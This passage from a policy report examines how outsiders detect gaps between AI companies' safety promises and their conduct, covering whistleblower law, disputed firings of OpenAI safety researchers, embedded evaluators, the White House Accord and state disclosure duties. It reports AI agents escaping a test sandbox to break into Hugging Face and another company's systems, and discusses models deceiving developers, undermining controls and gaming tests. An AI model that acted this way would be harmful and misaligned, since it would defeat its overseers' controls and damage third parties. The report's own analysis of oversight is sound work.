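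None of the four is known to publish how many complaints it receives or how they end, and OpenAI had not committed to do so by late 2025. Karl Koch, who founded a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has asked companies for these figures. Such figures would have been useful at Wells Fargo, whose hotline was producing hundreds of cases a year long before the city of Los Angeles sued. But the number of complaints is hard to interpret alone. A high number may reflect a culture that encourages complaints, as the bank told its examiners. A low number could mean that staff behave well or that they don't trust the hotline. Outcomes are more informative, particularly how many complaints the company upheld and how many complainants still work there a year later.

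California will publish a little of this information from January 2027, when the attorney general must start sending the legislature a yearly summary of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed, with identifying details removed.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around October 1, 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first said only that they had violated its protocols for sensitive information. The three then published a letter disputing this. On October 9, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" without saying what they had done, and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

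Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives the other two accounts. Balesni, who was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to people, said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could access because of an OpenAI technical error, and had reported it within minutes.

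OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of three safety researchers and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected a leak of model designs, and police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

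Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public evidence. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many people use them for privacy. A company that suspects spying has good reason to be strict. OpenAI's account and Korbak's could also both be partly true, since someone can break a rule about information while doing safety work in good faith. OpenAI could make its account easier to check, without revealing the information itself, by naming the rule it says each researcher broke.

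Even if Korbak's account is right, SB 53 might not have protected him. The law covers reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. Yet METR supplied the first outside signal about Anthropic's threshold, within 12 weeks. Evaluators depend on candid answers from staff, and employees who don't know what OpenAI allows them to disclose may now say less. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

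OpenAI had fired safety staff in disputed circumstances before. In 2024 it dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. These cases show how hard retaliation is to prove when the employer can give another reason and holds most of the records. They don't establish a pattern of retaliation, because a company that employs many safety researchers will sometimes have legitimate reasons to fire one.

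### What resignations can show

Several safety staff left more publicly that autumn. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. US senators were already calling for AI rules by September 10 in response to warnings from Anthropic researchers (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026).

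A resignation in protest is a costly signal, because the person gives up a salary and often future equity. How much outsiders should learn from it depends on how often people resign for other reasons. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a serious gap, and that a public resignation is three times as likely if it is hiding one. One resignation then raises the chance to 43%. If staff at honest companies resign in protest just as often, the chance stays at 20%.

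Coxon's reported warning could apply to an honest company, because someone who thinks it is reckless to build advanced AI at all can object to conduct that the company openly announces. Robinson's departure raises the more specific question of whether OpenAI's published safety reports matched its internal results, which he was well placed to know. But a complaint about culture isn't a claim that they differed.

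The most useful resignations come with a claim that others can investigate. Fortune's report on OpenAI's computing pledge, for example, appeared four days after Jan Leike's public complaint. Confidentiality agreements make such claims risky. When employees leave without explaining why, outsiders tend to guess at the reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for all the colleagues who had resigned, but he suspected they shared his view that the company was unprepared for the technology it was building. Platformer predicted that people's reactions to a June 2024 warning letter from AI company staff would depend on what they already thought of the AI safety movement.

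A lack of resignations is weak evidence that all is well, because some people stay in the hope of improving the company from inside and others can't afford to leave.

### Paying people to report

Rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose health care fraud, but the same system would not work well under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower who received 15% to 30%, as in health care cases, would get at most $150,000 to $300,000 per violation. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Only the attorney general can sue to collect SB 53's penalties, so employees could not pursue them if the state declined to act.

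Legislators could raise the penalties or pay a fixed sum for a confirmed report. If the reward grows with the penalty, an employee may gain by waiting while the gap gets worse, which would delay detection. A fixed sum would avoid that incentive. The US securities regulator already pays for tips that lead to large penalties, but a tip about a broken safety promise would qualify only if the company had violated securities law, for example by misleading investors.

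Whistleblower rewards work best for violations that a court can confirm. Many gaps at AI companies involve ambiguous wording or disputed estimates, and few people would risk their career for a payment that depends on how a judge interprets "large-scale internal deployment".

### Public statements of freedom to speak

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the 2024 post that estimated how many former employees might have signed the exit agreements, proposed an easier approach, inviting former OpenAI staff to say publicly that they were free to criticize the company so that the silence of the others would become more conspicuous. Some internet companies do something similar by posting a notice that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data and removing it if they receive one.

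A former employee's silence is informative only if most people who are free to speak say that they are. Suppose half of a company's former staff have signed a secret ban on criticism and can't say they are free to speak. If a share s of the other half say so, the chance that a silent person has signed the ban is 1/(2 − s).

| Share of free people who say so | Chance that a silent person has signed a ban |
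|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

When the post appeared, only about 1% of the people who might have signed had publicly reported their release, so outsiders could infer almost nothing from someone's silence. More people would probably take part if departing staff made the statement routinely, perhaps once a year. Repeating it would also reveal bans that people signed later, for instance when settling a dispute.

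One commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that a private contract might be able to require someone to make a false statement, which governments have less power to do. The commenter still found it hard to imagine OpenAI winning a lawsuit against someone for failing to lie. Another objected that people in policy and safety testing avoid criticizing companies anyway, so as not to seem partisan. A canary statement can't change that or release anyone from confidentiality. It would expose a secret ban on criticism like the one that went undetected at OpenAI for years, but it would do little to reveal a gap between mission and conduct that only confidential documents can prove.

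A former OpenAI employee who now works at METR favored a more direct idea. A company would mark certain public promises, such as a commitment to pause development at a given threshold, and let employees anonymously attach public corrections to them. If this worked, insiders could alert outsiders almost as soon as they knew of a gap. But the company would have to run the system honestly, and a correction from someone on a small team might be easy to trace.

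### Trade secrets and mistaken reports

Executives fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Such a release could also be dangerous at an AI company, because a rival or a hostile government might use stolen methods or model weights. This is a strong objection to publishing internal documents but a much weaker one to reporting to a regulator. SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports from California's public records law and directs the attorney general to weigh trade secrets and security before passing them on. A trusted official channel may even reduce leaks. Transformer's reporter, who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, found that nearly all had tried an official channel before going to the press.

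Employees can be wrong, or have a grudge or a financial interest. An engineer may see one failed test and not know that a colleague fixed the problem. SB 53 therefore protects a report only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it, and the authorities still have to investigate before penalizing anyone. Requiring certainty would discourage valid reports, since the company holds most of the evidence. A report can also be true when the person making it has a bad motive. Short sellers who stood to profit from a fall in Wirecard's share price were right to accuse the company of fraud.

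Confidential reporting protects company secrets and wrongly accused employers, but it also lets a regulator neglect a warning without the public finding out, as the OCC did for five years at Wells Fargo.

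## Audits, embedded evaluators and disclosure rules

Whistleblower laws help only if an insider decides to speak. An inspector with access to a company's files doesn't have to wait for that, and neither does the public if the law requires the company to publish the relevant facts. But the OCC's record at Wells Fargo showed that access alone achieves little. An inspection's value depends largely on what the inspector sets out to check and whether the public learns the result.

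### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An *embedded evaluator* is an independent assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. In an essay of September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day.

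Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. In its November reports, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

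On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors, each with a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that METR will set its own priorities within that run. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. The company Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work.

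The table compares three of these arrangements, using the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* for one of them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Commitments, incidents, models and training | Whether models undermine controls, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior |
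| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable; OpenAI must confirm what staff say, or Apollo must establish it independently | Redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Covers the company's promises? | Yes, under Amodei's pledge | Not directly | Not directly |

Only Anthropic's arrangement clearly covers promises, and the company has influenced which ones METR checks by dropping METR's planned review of how it divides computing power between safety and other work. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors mention conduct. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that assessors may ask whether staff followed the conditions of a *safety case*, a structured argument that the company manages an activity's risks adequately. But OpenAI's first assessments concern models,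 safeguards and monitoring, and would not have uncovered a shortfall in computing power like the one its safety team experienced in 2023.

The limits on publication would also have mattered in earlier cases. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Under its present terms, Transluce could not publish results about such a model, though its unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If an employee had told Apollo about the safety team's missing computing power, Apollo could have published the claim only after finding other evidence or getting OpenAI to confirm it. It could still have told readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something an employee said, which would have been a useful signal.

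OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, and its principles give developers time to fix problems first. Delay makes sense for a security weakness that attackers could exploit, but disclosing a broken promise doesn't carry that risk, and each day of delay means outsiders learn of it a day later.

Several researchers told NPR that OpenAI had delivered less than Altman promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that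 assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his dealings with METR, so employees have reason to want explicit permission, and the list may at least reassure those on it.

Even so, these terms are better than the ones OpenAI used a year earlier. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, and the contract terms were confidential. Apollo and Transluce have now described their terms publicly, and Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused.

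### Payment and independence

OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their findings, and that some declined. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR took no payment for its autumn work at Anthropic. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Refusing payment removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it leaves donors to fund the work and may limit how many companies an evaluator can cover.

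Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, whether or not it is paid, because it is too small and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

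METR's November reports weaken this criticism, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold that the company was about to describe to investors. However, one disagreement doesn't show what METR would do if a finding threatened its access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. This overstates the evaluators' powers, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Even with that protection, the examiners at Wells Fargo missed the problem.

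### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported the first dates:

| Date | What is due |
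|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |
| January 31, 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls |

The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards, so at first they will have no common rules to apply. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with independent "auditors or evaluators", but these jobs can be very different. An auditor normally gives an opinion on whether a company followed a set of rules, while Transluce will study the quality of a set of tests. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's November agreements well short of Altman's pledge, but thinks they could satisfy the Accord. If they do, a company can comply with the Accord without letting anyone check its promises.

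The standards will help outsiders most if they specify what auditors must examine, whether auditors may publish their findings, and what happens when a company fails. They would also have to be public. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a different document, a framework for evaluating AI models, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not release it. Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared the government might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start. If the standards for internal controls also stayed private, outsiders could learn that a company had passed its audit but not what the audit required.

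### Disclosure duties and the July intrusion

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state keeps those summaries confidential.

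Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

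The Hugging Face intrusion exposed two weaknesses in these rules. One is the definition of an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes behavior the developer was trying to provoke in a test. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they got past the block on internet access, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it.

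If the law had clearly covered the escape that an OpenAI team noticed around May 26, OpenAI would have had to report it by June 10, four weeks before the agents reached the internet again on July 8. With a 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due by May 29. But it would have gone to a state office, not to Hugging Face or the public.

The other weakness is that SB 53 requires public reports only when a developer releases a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depended on how OpenAI monitored and confined its agents, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. According to Nolan, Meta became the third major developer in early August to disclose that a model had broken into another company's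 systems during safety testing.

On September 22, OpenAI proposed opening its models to outside assessors earlier in development. As Constantin describes it, assessors would examine safety cases for training and internal use as well as for release, and ask whether the training rewards deception. This would address the gap in timing, but it would be voluntary. Altman has also called for a federal framework built on safety cases.

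OpenAI's earlier plan for federal law, published in June, would have Congress adopt state provisions from SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, then bar the states from regulating separately, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). If Congress copied the existing duties without extending them to models in training, federal law would have the same gap and the states could not close it.

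Regular reviews would not have to wait for a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to cover whole companies and to be repeatable at intervals, regardless of what they were releasing. METR still needed the developers' approval for what it disclosed.

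### Who should write the rules

AI developers mostly write the rules that an auditor would check them against, so a developer can pass by promising little. Gallagher made this point about Anthropic's compliance framework. Mandatory audits might encourage vaguer frameworks.

Accounting offers a partial answer. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules for listed American companies, and the SEC enforces them. Since 2002 another body, funded by fees on listed companies and brokers, has set standards for auditors and inspected their work. A similar standards body for AI could define a phrase such as "large-scale internal deployment" for every developer. With a shared definition, OpenAI and the Midas Project would have had much less to dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Fees could also pay evaluators without making them depend on the company they were examining.

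Some early work on outside evaluation is under way. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions evaluators work under, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. AEF-1 helps readers judge an evaluation, but it doesn't set requirements for developers. OpenAI's June plan would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone knows enough yet to write good safety standards. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies' claims about this are too general to verify or disprove, and a good test score may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on that test. Cotra wants evaluators to investigate the open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other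 companies could then copy what works, scientists elsewhere could join the debate, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

Her objection is persuasive for claims about how dangerous a model is. xAI's dishonesty limit, for example, is a precise rule that may have measured the wrong thing. The objection is much weaker for promises about amounts, dates and procedures. Establishing how many chips a team received, or whether a test took place before a release, doesn't require a science of AI control. A standards body could start with those promises and leave the harder questions until the evidence improves.

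Independent rules would still need auditors who apply them well. EY approved Wirecard's accounts under accounting rules that Wirecard had not written.

### Which measure might have shortened each lag

The estimates below are based on reasoning rather than findings. They generously assume that the company would have complied, that somebody would have read what it published, and that nothing else would have changed. The costs are also rough guesses, based on $400,000 a year in pay and overheads for an experienced evaluator.

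| Case | Recorded lag | Measure | Estimated lag | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx: scientists' private view | 55 months to detect | Special audit of Merck's internal assessments after the FDA's 2001 warning | 24 months | $400,000–800,000 |
| Vioxx: one-sided promotion | 18 months to recognize | FDA check of safety claims within 90 days | 3 months | Weeks of staff time |
| Study 329 | 23 months to detect | Public results within a year of the trial's end | None | Days of staff time |
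| Wells Fargo: first signal | 8 years to detect | Yearly count of sales misconduct cases | 3 years | Almost nothing |
| Wells Fargo: wide coverage | 5 years to recognize | Special audit of complaints in 2010, with public results | 16 months | About $1 million |
| Wirecard | 45 months to recognize | Special audit after the 2015 articles, with direct checks at banks | 9–18 months | Several million dollars |
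| Project Maven | 2–8 months to detect | Public register of military contracts and subcontracts | 1–2 months | Small |
| Dragonfly | 16 months to detect | Embedded evaluator free to check any promise | 6–12 months | $2.4 million a year for six people |
| Instagram research | 6 months to detect | Public register of studies on users' well-being, with results due in a year | None | Days per study |
| Project Mercury (alleged) | 5 years to detect | The same register | 1 year | Days per study |
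| OpenAI's exit agreements | 5 years to detect | Publication of standard contract terms | None | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | 5–10 months to detect | Quarterly figure for safety computing power | 1–4 months | Days per quarter |
| OpenAI's earlier warnings | Up to 3 months to detect | Public incident reports within 15 days, covering models under test | 2 weeks | Days per incident |
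| OpenAI's for-profit structure (disputed) | 4–5 years to recognize | Dated log of changes to commitments | Perhaps no change | Almost nothing |
| xAI's legal status | A year or more to recognize | The same kind of log | 1 month | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI's removal of "safely" | Up to 25 months in all | The same kind of log | 1 month | Almost nothing |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 5 weeks to recognize | Each limit printed beside the test result | Days | Almost nothing |
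| GPT-5.3-Codex (disputed) | Unknown from internal use | Public notice when large-scale internal use begins | Days | Small, once someone defines "large-scale" |
| Deep Think (disputed) | Unresolved | Test dates in the model card | None | Almost nothing |
| Anthropic's threshold (disputed) | 12 weeks to detect | Immediate right to publish a comparison of the public and private wordings | 1–2 weeks | A few days' work |

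None of these measures would have made detection much faster for Google's weapons pledge or Anthropic's new scaling policy, which outsiders noticed almost at once. Hugging Face's own investigators also found the July intrusion within days.

The three-year estimate for Wells Fargo assumes that the bank had published its case numbers from 2002. By early 2005, readers could have seen that they had risen roughly tenfold since 2000. Readers might have accepted the bank's explanation that a high number reflected a healthy culture, so the estimate applies only to the first signal. The 16-month estimate for wide coverage is the time that later passed between the Los Angeles lawsuit and the settlement. If the OCC had ordered a special audit in January 2010 and events had moved as quickly, the facts would have been public by May 2011, more than five years earlier than they were.

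For Wirecard, the lower estimate allows three months to hire an auditor and six for the work, the same six months KPMG took. KPMG had years of newspaper reporting to guide it, and an auditor in 2015 would have had far less, so 18 months may be more realistic. Writing to the banks would have cost little, but a large team tracing payments through partner companies in several countries would have been expensive.

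OpenAI already set its computing budgets every quarter, so reporting the safety team's share would have taken little extra work. It could have protected commercial secrets by publishing the percentage of the pledge delivered rather than the number of chips. A figure for July to September 2023 could have appeared that October, seven months before Leike's complaint. To calculate the percentage, OpenAI would have had to define the 20%, which might itself have exposed the disagreement.

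The estimates for registers are also optimistic because companies can disclose late. Sponsors of drug trials often post results late despite a legal duty, and a company with an embarrassing result has more reason than most to delay.

Dragonfly is the secret case that would be hardest to detect sooner. Only a few hundred people knew of the project, and an evaluator embedded at Google might have worked there for a year without hearing of it. A log of commitments would not have helped, because Google did not change its public statements. The facts about OpenAI's for-profit structure were already public, and a log could not have settled whether the structure broke a promise.

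### The price of inside access

Bot Mutiny's staffing figures put METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic at about half a person-year, or $210,000 at the assumed rate. Apollo's six people for four months come to two person-years, or $800,000. Keeping six evaluators at a developer all year would cost $2.4 million, about half a percent of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large. These sums leave out computing and the developer's staff time. Staff time could easily cost more than the evaluators' pay if engineers have to build secure ways to share sensitive data.

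The shortage of qualified evaluators may be a bigger obstacle than money. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other organizations could do the same job. If AI organizations published figures, dates and standard contracts themselves, evaluators could concentrate on questions that require inside access.

Disclosure rules have a less visible drawback, because companies can avoid disclosure by changing what they do. A company that must publish its studies of teenagers' well-being may commission fewer of them, and one that must log every change to its promises may make vaguer promises. Legislators could reduce the problem of vague promises by requiring every large developer to report certain figures, such as the share of computing power that goes to safety research, whatever it has promised. The loss of research is harder to prevent, since requiring companies to publish their studies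 doesn't make them want to do more.
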